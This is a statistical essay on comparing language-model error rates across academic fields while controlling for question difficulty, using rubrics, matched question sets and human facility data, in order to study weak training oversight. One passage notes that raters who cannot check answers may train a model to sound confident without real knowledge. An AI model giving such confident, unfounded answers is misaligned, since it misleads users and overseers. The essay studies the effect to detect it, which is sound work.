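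In one PISA question, students calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps and a given formula. In the PISA sample of 15-year-olds, 19% got it right. Romero and colleagues described that sample in their prompt and told the model to allow for differences in age, health and schooling, and for what people forget after they leave school. They used five models and 27 wordings of each prompt.

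They converted each estimated share p into an empirical level, L = 0.5 − log₁₀ p, so L rises by one when p falls tenfold. For each kind of demand, they kept the questions on which that demand was highest, averaged L at each rated level and fitted a straight line with slope m to the averages. The base B = 10^m is the factor by which the success rate falls from one rated level to the next. If the rule of thumb were right, B would be 10 for every kind of demand.

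| Demand | Estimated base | Fall in success from level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 31.95 | about 1,000,000-fold |
| Attention | 17.19 | about 87,000-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.70 | about 2,000-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | about 670-fold |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.74 | about 9-fold |
| Comprehension | 1.60 | about 7-fold |

By the rule of thumb, the success rate should fall 10,000-fold from level 1 to level 5. Romero and colleagues consider the knowledge scale close enough to this rule to leave unadjusted, but they put the base for comprehension at about 1, which means that success is hardly rarer at higher levels. The same level therefore does not represent the same difficulty for every kind of demand. At level 3, the fitted lines imply that about 20 times as many people succeed on comprehension questions as on knowledge questions.

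All five areas of knowledge share one base, which is a drawback when comparing law with physics. If the true base were 3 for applied sciences and 8 for natural sciences, success would fall 9-fold between levels 1 and 3 in law and 64-fold in physics, and a pooled estimate would hide the difference. The sources could hardly supply separate estimates anyway, because they cover reading, mathematics, science, geography and general reasoning but include no test of law.

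### How good the population estimates are

Nobody knows the true success rate of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues tested language models on a smaller extrapolation. They gave the models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample. The obvious benchmark is to assume that the full sample did exactly as well as the subgroup.

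| | Average error, language models | Average error, no adjustment | Correlation, language models | Correlation, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 6.8 points | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 12.9 points | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.83 |

The language models helped on ICAR. On TIMSS, only two of the five had a smaller average error than making no adjustment, and the improvement was less than a point. All five ordered the questions less accurately than no adjustment did. Yet this task is easier than estimating the world's success rate, because the subgroup is part of the sample whose result the model has to predict.

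On TIMSS, the correlation averaged about 0.59 in a group of mostly Western and English-speaking countries, including the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues reply that the method gets worse predictably, rather than randomly, as cultural distance from the models' training text increases. This fairly describes the errors, but most of the world's population lives outside the countries where the method worked.

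The models also differed in their estimates of worldwide success. On 57 TIMSS prompts, DeepSeek V3.1's estimates differed from the test takers' actual results by 9 points on average, while the other four models' differed by 43 to 45 points. DeepSeek's estimates must therefore have differed from each of the other models' by at least 34 points on average, so an analyst's choice of model could change the calibrated levels considerably.

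Romero and colleagues think better models and more data can overcome the weak TIMSS results. They also defend using a human reference in general. They argue that the world's population can define a unit of difficulty, just as people could define a unit of length from the average human foot and then measure anything with it. This answers the complaint that the reference is arbitrary. But an arbitrary unit of length works only if it stays the same from one object to the next, and an analyst comparing fields needs to know whether a level stays the same from law to physics.

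Even perfect calibration would cause a problem in studies of oversight. Almost everyone is a novice in both law and physics, so the world's success rate is close to that of novices. Adjusting for it could remove part of the effect of weak oversight, just as adjusting for novice accuracy does. Levels based on stages of education reduce this problem if raters judge how much training a question needs rather than how few people could answer it.

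### Objections to a language model as rater

GPT-4o may misjudge the difficulty of questions in the fields where it is least accurate. If poor oversight left it with errors about tax law, it might miss the trap in a tax question and rate the question as easy. Other models with the same errors would fail the question, and the adjusted gap would be too large. If GPT-4o instead rated questions as hard whenever it had trouble with them, the adjusted gap would be too small.

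Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to filter the questions. They dropped 16% of their initial set because GPT-4o gave the lowest possible score to the answer key's accuracy or to the question's objectivity or clarity. A person who reviewed 50 answer keys with this score agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and was unsure about 62%. GPT-4o may therefore have wrongly rejected some correct keys. If it did so more often in badly overseen fields, the filter removed errors that a study of oversight is meant to detect.

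Zhou and colleagues reply that demand levels have no correct values to check ratings against, and that human ratings aren't a gold standard. Their human raters lacked knowledge of some subjects, misread some terms and got tired. A model's ratings are at least reproducible and should improve with better models. They propose judging the ratings partly by whether they predict which questions a model will get right.

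They tested this by training a program for each of the 15 models to predict the model's success from the 18 demand levels and the guessing score. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program assigned the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure fell to 81% for kinds of task not seen in training and to 75% for unseen benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the questions' full text did equally well on familiar material but scored only 69% on unseen benchmarks.

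The ratings therefore contain information about difficulty. But good predictions don't show that a given level is equally difficult in every area, because the program receives the five knowledge ratings as separate inputs. If level 3 in applied sciences were as easy as level 2 in natural sciences, the program could learn this from the models' answers and predict just as well.

The predictions also leave much unexplained, especially for models trained to reason. For o1, the figure on unseen benchmarks was 71%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to gaps in the range of questions, a shortage of very hard ones, and errors in rating and grading. They invite other researchers to add to the 18 rubrics, which they don't claim are complete.

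The rubrics don't cover a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues rate questions for how strongly they elicit such tendencies, including the tendency to answer without the necessary knowledge. Some tendencies cause errors both when they are too weak and when they are too strong, so they give each question a range of suitable values instead of a single level. Combining tendencies with abilities gave better predictions than using either alone. This matters for oversight because raters who can't check answers in a field may teach a model to sound confident without changing its knowledge. The resulting errors would appear in ADeLe as low ability in that field.

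## Matched question sets

Researchers can choose questions that are equally hard in both fields instead of adjusting for difficulty after a test. They can write parallel questions, which share a structure and differ only in field, or search existing questions for pairs of similar difficulty. They then subtract the model's error rate in one field from its error rate in the other.

### Writing parallel questions

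A physics question might ask for the pressure of a gas, given its amount, temperature and volume. A parallel chemistry question might ask for the pH of a weak acid, given its concentration and dissociation constant. In both, the solver recalls a formula, puts in the numbers and calculates.

*IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) presents 144 such pairs in physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. The two questions in a pair are meant to require the same three to five steps but no scientific knowledge in common. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote partners for questions from existing benchmarks, and three language models rated each pair from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including equal difficulty. A pair passed only if every rating was at least 4, and about half did. Two PhD-level annotators then checked a sample. Among the pairs they agreed on, they rejected only one of the 17 that the models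 had accepted.

Accuracy on these questions differs strikingly from accuracy on the science questions in MMLU.

| | Physics, MMLU | Biology, MMLU | Physics, IsoSci | Biology, IsoSci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 71.6% | 92.0% | 69.3% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.2% | 95.6% | 65.3% | 58.3% |
| o3-mini | 43.6% | 84.8% | 52.0% | 34.7% |

Three models did better in biology than in physics on MMLU but worse on IsoSci. A fourth, Qwen3-32B, did better in biology on both, but the gap fell from 37 points on MMLU to 14 on IsoSci. IsoSci has only about 70 questions per field, so its gaps are uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-4o mini runs from 25 points worse in biology to 6 points better. Still, the model's gap changed by 30 points between the two benchmarks, which is too much to be chance.

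Matching may not fully explain the swing. All the physics questions came from existing benchmarks, so models may have seen them in training, while Claude wrote 47 of the 72 biology questions and every earth science question. Claude also wrote the answers to its questions, and some are wrong. One chemistry question printed in the paper lists the same answer as the physics question it was based on, a probability of 0.6247, but the correct answer using the chemistry question's numbers is about 0.88. The pair also tests little physics or chemistry, since both questions are about the statistics of sample means.

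A cleaner comparison would use only the 25 pairs that match a physics question with a biology question, because the other physics questions are matched with questions in chemistry or earth science.

In *Disentangling Logic* (2024), Hua, Zhu and colleagues used a language model to rewrite 256 logic puzzles for each of 11 subject areas. In one puzzle, C is true if A or B is true, and the solver must decide what follows about B if C is false. In the geography version, land that has risen or eroded strongly has tall mountains, this area has none, and the solver must decide whether it has eroded strongly. Across the models tested, all now old, mathematics and philosophy were the hardest subjects and "people and self" was generally the easiest.

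The puzzles had the same logical structure in every subject, so the differences between subjects more likely come from the content or the wording. Hua and colleagues instead suggest that mathematics and philosophy demand more abstract reasoning. The paper's own mathematics example is worded incorrectly. The rule's conclusion is that there is enough information to update a probability distribution, but the question then gives a different statement as false, so strictly nothing follows.

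Even the questions in a well-written pair may not be equally hard. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that both people and models tend to reason more accurately when the content agrees with how the world works. Hua and colleagues left out history because solvers could often answer from known facts without reasoning. Giving two questions the same structure also doesn't make the knowledge they require equally obscure. More people may know the gas law than the formula for a weak acid, so researchers still need to test both versions on people.

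Parallel questions also cover only what two fields have in common. Physics and chemistry both have formulas to apply, but much of law has no counterpart in either.

### Selecting questions of similar difficulty

Selecting matched sets from existing questions requires a difficulty score for each question. The score can be any of the measures described so far, such as facility or a demand level. For a study of oversight, expert facility is usually the safest measure, because matching on novice facility or on other models' answers can remove the effect under study. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the model's results, so they can't pick the one that gives the gap they expected.

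They must then decide how far apart in difficulty two partners may be. This limit should be in log-odds, because percentage points understate differences near 0% and 100%. In the earlier regression example, each logit of difficulty lowered the model's log-odds of success by 0.5, or about 12 points of accuracy near 50%. With a limit of 0.4 logits, matching could therefore create a false gap of about 5 points if the harder partner always came from the same field. Some imbalance is likely, because the harder field has more questions at the hard end of whatever range the limit allows. A stricter limit reduces the imbalance but leaves more questions without a partner.

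Matching discards any question that has no partner in the other field. In the worked example at the start, 70% of field A's questions were easy, compared with 30% of field B's. With 100 questions in each field, an analyst can form 30 easy pairs and 30 hard pairs, and must discard 40 questions from each field. Half of the pairs are easy, so the matched gap is 4 points, the same as the adjusted gap for an even mix. Researchers should report how many questions they discarded and how hard those were, because the result applies only to the questions they kept.

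*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a study of people rather than models, used a simple form of selection. It took 80 questions from cognitive tests with known accuracy in the population, and called a question easy if more than 60% of people answered it correctly. It then divided the questions into four blocks of 20, balancing difficulty and topic. Every question had five options, so the format was balanced too. Two levels of difficulty are too coarse for comparing fields, though, because a question that 61% of people answer correctly and one that 95% answer correctly both count as easy.

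Matched questions may still differ in ways that affect models more than people. In *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT's Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions*, an older version of ChatGPT answered 58.2% of standard medical questions correctly but only 27.1% of those with tables. If a fifth of the medical questions had tables and none of the law questions did, that alone could create an accuracy gap of about 6 percentage points.

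Researchers should therefore compare the two sets on format, length, images and number of answer options. If the sets differ, the simplest remedy is to pair only questions of the same kind, such as four-option questions without images. Length may matter less than expected, since Hua and colleagues found little or no correlation between the length of their puzzles and model performance. But a law question that summarises a whole case could be far longer than any of those puzzles.

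### When the fields barely overlap

Suppose the law questions have facilities from 40% to 95% and the physics questions from 10% to 70%. Only questions between 40% and 70% can be matched. If the model does 2 points worse in physics on the matched questions, the gap on harder physics questions could still be 10 points or zero, because there are no law questions to compare them with. This seriously limits a study of oversight, because raters may be worst at checking the hardest questions.

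Regression is limited by the same lack of data, but its output doesn't show this. The fitted curve for law extends into a range with no law questions, so the estimated gap there depends on the curve having the right shape. An analyst who uses regression should therefore plot the difficulties in both fields first and report the gap only for the range they share.

There can also be gaps in difficulty inside the shared range. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only on questions within a band of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring questions in a benchmark, no test can reliably detect the improvement, however often the model answers the questions. The same reasoning applies to a difference between fields that exists only within such a band.

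The remedy is to add questions. Sun and colleagues wrote an algorithm, BenchFill, that rewrites existing questions to reach a target difficulty. Adding three questions to a benchmark reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps in difficulty by 21% to 39%. The same approach could supply easy physics questions. But Sun and colleagues estimated difficulty from models' answers, so a study that matches on human difficulty would have to test the new questions on people.

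### Unreliable difficulty scores

Questions with identical scores may not be equally hard, because the scores contain chance error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between questions. Suppose reliability is 0.8 in both fields, the average facility is 70% in field A and 50% in field B, and an analyst matches questions with an observed facility of 60%.

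In field A, 60% is a low score. Some of these questions really are harder than average for the field, but others scored low because the people who took them happened to do badly. In field B, 60% is a high score, and some of those questions were lucky. If everyone in the population took the questions, the scores would tend to move back towards each field's average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The expected true facility is the field's average plus 0.8 times the question's distance from it:

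- Field A: 70 + 0.8 × (60 − 70) = 62%
- Field B: 50 + 0.8 × (60 − 50) = 58%

The matched questions in field B are therefore still 4 points harder. In general, the difference that remains after matching is the original difference multiplied by one minus the reliability, which here is 20 × 0.2 = 4 points.

A reliability of 0.8 is hard to reach. If the questions' true facilities have a standard deviation of 20 points within each field, about 20 people must answer each question. With three people, reliability is only about 0.4, and matching leaves about 12 points of a 20-point difficulty gap between fields.

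Regression has the same bias. Suppose the model's accuracy rises by half a point for each point of true facility and is otherwise the same in both fields. The model does 10 points worse in B, entirely because the questions are harder. Noise flattens the estimated slope from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the regression adjusts for only 0.4 × 20 = 8 of those points. The other 2 look like a weakness in field B. Matching gives the same false gap of 2 points, because the matched questions still differ by 4 points of true facility.

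The best-documented case involves photographs rather than academic fields. In the ImageNet benchmark, models identify the object in a picture. Recht and colleagues built a second version, ImageNet-v2, mostly to test whether models had become too specialised to the first. They scored each picture by the share of about ten people who agreed that it showed the named object, and matched the new pictures to the old ones on this score. For example, if 40% of the old goldfish pictures scored between 60% and 80%, so did 40% of the new ones. Models' accuracy was still 11.7 percentage points lower on the new set.

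Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, attribute most of this drop to noise in the scores. The new pictures came from a pool that was probably less clear on average, so their high scores were often due to chance. In the original measurements, the new set averaged 73% and the old set 71%. When 40 new people judged each picture, the new set averaged 80.7% and the old set 85.2%.

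There are several ways to correct the bias:

- **Test more people.** In the example above, 80 people per question would raise reliability to about 0.94 and leave about 1 point of the 20-point difference.
- **Measure the chosen questions again.** The analyst selects questions using one group's answers and checks the balance with another's. When Engstrom and colleagues did this with the original ImageNet-v2 data, the scores used for selection were 2 to 3 points too high.
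- **Shrink the scores before matching.** The analyst moves each score towards its own field's average, as in the calculation above. A question with an observed 60% in field A then matches one with 65% in field B, because both have an expected true facility of 62%. Using the shrunken scores in the regression restores the slope of 0.5 and removes the false gap.
- **Model the noise.** Engstrom and colleagues first matched on the new 40-person scores, which reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. They then used the jackknife, a method that leaves out one person at a time to estimate how the result depends on the number of people, and got 4.6. Finally, they fitted a statistical model of the true scores and the chance error around them, which gave 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5.

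About 70% of the original drop therefore came from imperfect matching. Engstrom and colleagues think the true figure may be higher, because they didn't allow for some people being more willing than others to accept any picture. But shrinking requires a good estimate of reliability within each field. Estimating reliability from the pooled fields would count the difference between their averages as real variation and make the scores look more reliable than they are.

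### Benchmarks that keep only what models get wrong

Many developers of hard benchmarks discard questions that existing models answer correctly. This keeps the benchmark useful for longer, but it can change the mix of questions differently in each field.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions in each of two fields, and 20 in each field have a wrong answer key. An old model gets 10% of the correctly keyed questions wrong in field A and 50% in field B, and its answers never match a wrong key. The developers keep only the questions where its answer differs from the key. A new model then solves half of the correctly keyed questions that the old one got wrong, and all of those it got right.

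| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions kept | 118 | 510 |
| Share of kept questions with a wrong key | 17% | 4% |
| New model's error, all questions | 6.9% | 26.5% |
| New model's error, kept questions | 58% | 52% |

The new model is much better in field A but looks worse there on the filtered benchmark, because the filter removed most of the questions in A that showed the model's strength and left a higher proportion of questions with wrong answer keys. Matching on expert difficulty afterwards can't restore the discarded questions.

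*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes a filter of this kind, used to build Humanity's Last Exam. A short-answer question passed only if every model tested got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Text-only questions were tested on six models, including GPT-4o and o1, but questions with images were tested on only four, so the filter was weaker for fields with many images. About 13,000 questions passed out of more than 70,000 attempts, and reviewers reduced these to 2,500 for the public set.

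Mathematics makes up 41% of that set, physics 9% and chemistry 7%. These shares could reflect who submitted questions or how often models failed in each field. To separate the two, researchers would need to know how many questions the filter rejected in each field.

Expert reviewers disagreed with about 15% of the answers in the public set, and with about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. Disagreement doesn't always mean that the answer key is wrong, but the filter tends to keep questions with wrong keys because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

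Chance affects this filter too. OpenAI's o1 got 8.0% right on the finished benchmark, although it had already failed nearly every question. A model that gives different answers on different attempts will sometimes fail a question it can usually solve, and the filter selects for those failures. The paper therefore warns against reading much into small differences between scores close to zero.

OpenAI's FrontierScience covers physics, chemistry and biology. Its public set has 100 questions in the style of international science olympiads and 60 research tasks. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that the developers discarded some tasks that the company's internal models got right, and that they expect the benchmark to be somewhat biased against those models. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%, so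 a small bias could have changed which came first. The same filter could bias a comparison between fields. If the internal models were best at physics, the filter would have removed more questions from physics than from the other fields, and GPT-5.2 might look weaker in physics than it is.

Developers could reduce the problem by publishing the rejected questions, or at least the number rejected in each field. They could instead filter by human accuracy. Testing a model from another company helps only partly, because models often share weaknesses.

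### How many questions a comparison needs

Matching costs questions, and a comparison of two fields needs many to begin with. Suppose the true error rates are p₁ and p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions in each field. For error rates of 10% and 15%, this is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680. If half of the questions have no partner, researchers must start with about 1,360 per field.

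Few benchmarks are this large. ADeLe has fewer than 400 questions each in law and physics, enough to tell an error rate of 10% from one of about 17% if none are dropped. IsoSci has about 70 questions per field, which at the accuracy of its better models is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 23 points or more. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, but only about 175 of them (7%) are on chemistry.

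Pairing can reduce the number of questions needed if the model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between partners, about 480 pairs would be enough. But adjusting for difficulty usually shrinks the gap, and a smaller gap takes more questions to detect. If half of the 5-point gap came from difficulty, researchers would have to distinguish error rates of 10% and 12.5%, which takes about 2,500 questions per field without pairing. Running the model many times on the same questions can't replace adding more questions, because it doesn't show how the model would do on others from the field.

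## When questions that are hard for people are not hard for models

Most of the measures described so far, from expert facility to rubrics based on stages of education, are meant to capture how hard a question is for people. Analysts who use them to adjust a model's error rate assume that the model tends to fail the questions people find hard. Researchers check this by correlating people's results with the model's across questions. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means that people's results don't help predict the model's, and a negative value means that the model does better on questions people find harder.

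### How well human difficulty predicts model errors

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested 18 open models on 549 multiple-choice questions from NAEP, the US school assessment (252 in reading, 204 in US history and 93 in economics), and 504 reading questions from Cambridge exams for learners of English. For each question, the study averaged the probability that a model gave to the correct option over four orderings of the options. It then correlated these averages with the questions' facility, the share of students who answered correctly.

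The correlation depended heavily on the subject. Among the four Cambridge levels, it was highest for the lowest, at 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. In NAEP, most of the statistically significant correlations were in reading and grade 8 history. On some grade 4 history questions, the correlation was significantly negative for some models, which gave the right answer a higher probability when pupils found the question harder. With so many tests, a few such results would occur by chance. The models also agreed with one another much more than with the students, so a similar pattern across 18 models is weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be.

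In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at right and wrong answers instead of probabilities. They fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models, including GPT-5, and compared the resulting question difficulties with those from student testing. The last two columns show how many questions at least 19 of the 21 models answered correctly.

| Questions | Number | Correlation | Nearly all models correct, all questions | Nearly all models correct, hardest third for students |
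|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam (USMLE) | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

The low figure for medicine is partly a ceiling effect. For three-quarters of the medical questions, at least 19 of the 21 models answered correctly, so the estimated difficulty depends on whether one or two of the weakest models missed the question. But the last two columns suggest that the ceiling isn't the whole explanation. In SAT mathematics, the share of questions that nearly all the models answered correctly was much lower among those that students found hardest, while in medicine it hardly fell.

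Memorisation may have contributed. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, correctly answered 71% of the medical questions but only 23% of the SAT mathematics questions, which would be odd if it had worked out the medical answers rather than recalled them.

When a model answers most questions correctly, its probabilities seem to carry more information about human difficulty than its right and wrong answers do. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, tested 13 open models on the same medical licensing questions and on 528 from the US exam for physician assistants. The best correlation between one model's right and wrong answers and human difficulty was 0.27 in both exams. Using the probability of the correct option raised it to 0.33 and 0.39, close to the 0.40 from the Spanish specialty-training examinations. These figures slightly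 overstate how well the method works because they come from whichever of the 13 models did best.

*From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (Tang, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on questions from the GRE, a US exam for graduate admissions. The set included questions with one, two or three missing words, and quantitative questions that the exam's publisher labels medium or hard. The models' scores showed no clear decline from the easier to the harder questions, while the human testers did significantly worse on the harder ones. There were only five human testers, all students who had recently prepared for such exams, and the number of blanks is a crude measure of difficulty. Still, more blanks make a lucky guess less likely, so some decline would be expected even if the vocabulary were equally easy for a model in every question.

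Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) reported a similar result in *GAOKAO-EVAL*. They gave models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B questions from China's college entrance exam, using exam papers published only after the open models they tested were released. A Rasch curve predicted the scores less accurately than using the average score for every question would have. Models' scores also varied widely among questions of similar difficulty. But the difficulty ratings combined human judgement with comparisons made by language models, so the mismatch was not purely with difficulty for people.

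In other cases, questions that are harder for people are also harder for models, but only modestly. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles, each of which people had attempted three times. Aya Expanse 32B solved 17.8% of the puzzles that people got wrong all three times and 46.8% of those they got right all three times. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people got wrong every time, and a manual inspection of these puzzles found no single explanation.

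Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested models on 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles, in which players form words from seven letters. Models' success on each word correlated at 0.28 to 0.42 with human success rates, which came from 10,000 players per puzzle. With that many players, the human success rates have almost no random error, so better human data would not have raised the correlation much.

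### Human difficulty inside the model

The best evidence on the other side comes from models' internal states, the numbers a model computes as it reads a text. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a label from these numbers, on up to 60 models. For problems from the AMC, a US mathematics competition, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty on problems it had not seen. For programming problems from the website Codeforces, the correlation was 0.81.

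The best probe reached only 0.58 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose difficulty labels came from language models' success rates. Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked probes as a small mathematics model went through reinforcement learning, and they conclude that human labels are the more stable signal. Probes for human difficulty held steady or improved, while probes for model-derived difficulty lost up to half their accuracy in some layers.

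These results don't show that models fail on the same questions as people. A teacher can recognise a question that pupils will find hard and still answer it easily, and a model might do the same. The correlations of 0.88 and 0.58 also come from different problems as well as different labels. Competition problems probably vary more in difficulty than school word problems, and a narrow range of difficulty lowers a correlation.

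The probes could still be useful where nobody has tested people. An analyst could train a probe on a few hundred questions with known facility and use it to estimate facility for the rest. The probe would need training data from every field in the comparison, because Lugoloobi and Russell tested theirs only on mathematics and programming.

It isn't clear whether larger models' difficulties are becoming more like people's. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tested models on garden-path sentences, which readers tend to misread at first, and found that larger models' item-by-item results were closer to people's. All the models' results matched people's well on which of six sentence types were hardest on average. When Li and colleagues asked models to predict how hard students would find each question, GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4.1, with average correlations of 0.34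 and 0.44 respectively.

### What a shallow slope does to an adjustment

A weak relationship between human difficulty and model error limits how much of a gap an adjustment can remove. In a regression on the log-odds scale,

adjustment = slope × difference in mean difficulty

where the slope is the fall in the model's log-odds of success for each extra logit of human difficulty. Suppose field B's questions are 0.5 logits harder for people than field A's, and the slope is 0.3. The adjustment is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 logits. If the model scores 90% in A and 83% in B, the raw gap is 0.61 logits, and 0.46 remain. With a slope of 1, the same difference in difficulty would have removed 0.5 logits and left only 0.11. (In a logistic regression these subtractions are approximate, because of the non-collapsibility described earlier.)

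The correlation largely determines the slope. If human and model difficulties have the same spread, a correlation of 0.3 gives a slope of 0.3, and human difficulty explains only 9% of the variation in model difficulty.

It helps to split a question's difficulty for the model into two parts, sD + U. Here D is its difficulty for people, s is the slope, and U is everything that makes the question hard for the model but not for people. If weak oversight adds an effect O in field B, the gap between the fields is

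gap = s(D_B − D_A) + (U_B − U_A) + O

where D_A, D_B, U_A and U_B are averages for each field. Adjusting for human difficulty removes only the first term. In the example, the remaining 0.46 logits could be entirely due to oversight. Or field B might ask about rarer facts, so that U_B − U_A is 0.40 and oversight accounts for only 0.06. Human test results can't distinguish these cases, however many people take the test. Matching questions on facility has the same weakness, because two questions with equal D can have very different U.

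A shallow slope can also come from random error in the difficulty scores, which the analyst can correct for. But if the scores are reliable and the slope is still 0.3, then 0.15 logits is the right adjustment for human difficulty. A large remaining gap then means only that human difficulty was a poor measure of how hard the questions are for the model.

Researchers should therefore publish the slope and its margin of error alongside the adjusted gap. Without them, readers can't tell whether the adjustment had much chance of removing the gap.

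### When the slope differs between fields

The correlations above vary by subject, so the slopes probably do too. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering correctly are 2.5 − 0.8D in law and 1.9 − 0.2D in physics, where D is a question's difficulty for people, measured in logits.

| Difficulty for people | Model's accuracy in law | Model's accuracy in physics |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 96% | 89% |
| 0 | 92% | 87% |
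| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 71% | 82% |

As with the ADeLe curves of unequal steepness, the direction of the gap depends on the level of difficulty, so no single adjusted gap describes it. The size of the adjustment also depends on which field's slope is used. If the average difficulty is 0 in law and 0.5 in physics, the average log-odds are 2.5 and 1.8, a raw gap of 0.7. Adjusting law to the average difficulty of physics uses the law slope, which removes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 logits and leaves a gap of 0.3. Adjusting physics to the average difficulty of law uses the physics slope, which removes 0.1 logits and leaves a gap of 0.6.

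Both calculations are correct, but for different sets of questions. A regression that forces the slopes to be equal gives a third answer, which depends on how the questions are spread across difficulty levels. The analyst should let the slopes differ and report the gap at several levels of difficulty within the range that both fields cover.

Slopes can differ because a model knows almost nothing about some topics. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models correctly answered 60% of beginner, 52% of intermediate and 48% of expert questions in a French trivia game. On the six topics that models found hardest, they scored close to chance at all three levels, while the accuracy of five French speakers fell gradually. The models' flat scores are partly a floor effect, because a model that is already guessing can't do much worse on an expert question. The medical questions have the opposite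 problem, because nearly every model scores near the top of the scale. A comparison between a model's best and worst fields is therefore especially likely to involve unequal slopes.

The way a question is presented may also affect whether people and models find the same questions hard. *FriendBench* (2026) had people and models judge how familiar two speakers were with each other, using 96 conversations presented as text, audio or video. Difficulty for people was strongly associated with difficulty for models in audio, but only marginally in text. These results combine all the models' answers, and single models gave a noisier signal.

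An analyst also can't adjust one model's error using the slope between difficulty and error estimated for another model. Tuck and Verma found that from the easiest quarter of Spelling Bee words to the hardest, the share of words found fell 19-fold for Qwen3-4B and 2.5-fold for GPT-5-mini.

Weak oversight could make a slope steeper. If raters could check easy law questions but not hard ones, training might improve only the model's answers to the easy ones. But a steep slope in law would be weak evidence for this, since a ceiling in physics or a shortage of text on advanced law could produce the same pattern.

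### What else makes a question hard for a model

The term U stands for several things that researchers can measure.

The clearest reason that people and models find different questions hard is how rarely a fact appears in training text. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) took 3,968 Japanese questions from a quiz app that publishes players' success rates, and checked whether each answer had its own Wikipedia article.

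| | Answer has an article | Answer has no article or redirect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 87.3% |
| Sarashina2 70B | 93.8% | 81.6% |
| Swallow 70B | 91.7% | 70.7% |
| Players | 41.9% | 40.5% |

GPT-4o's error rate was nearly four times as high on questions without an article, but the players did about equally well on both kinds. Their scores were low partly because the game let them answer before the question was complete. That would distort the comparison only if they interrupted one kind of question more than the other.

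Grading may explain some of the models' drop, because answers without an article vary more in spelling. When Sugiura and colleagues used GPT-4o to accept alternative spellings, its own score on these questions rose from 61.5% to 87.3%. Any valid spellings it still rejected would make these questions look harder than they are.

Such a difference can create a gap in error between fields that difficulty for people can't explain. If 10% of the answers in field A and 50% in field B had no article, and none were redirects, GPT-4o's error rate would be about 4% in A and 8% in B. The players' scores would differ by barely half a point, so adjusting for their facility would leave almost the whole gap.

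Numerical answers may also be harder for models, though the evidence is weaker. In the Japanese quiz, Sarashina2 correctly answered 83.7% of the 141 questions with numerical answers, compared with 91.8% of all questions. GPT-4o's scores were 92.2% on numerical questions and 95.0% overall, a difference small enough to be chance. Sugiura and colleagues suggest that many of these questions, such as how many US states have a coastline, require counting and so depend on many separate facts.

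Tang and colleagues found a much larger difference on the GRE. GPT-5 correctly answered 84.1% of questions that ask which of two quantities is larger, but only 33.9% of those that require typing in a number. The human testers scored 68.1% and 73.7%. One question in the second group asks for the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 111. GPT-5 is unlikely to fail most questions like that, so the prompt or the grading may partly explain its low score.

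Tables, charts and images can make the order of difficulty for models the reverse of the order for people. *Humanity's First Exam* found that people did best on questions about images and worst on mathematics and algorithms, while models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on images (83%). People and models were scored on different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. Among the final questions, those that all four people solved were no easier for models than those that three solved.

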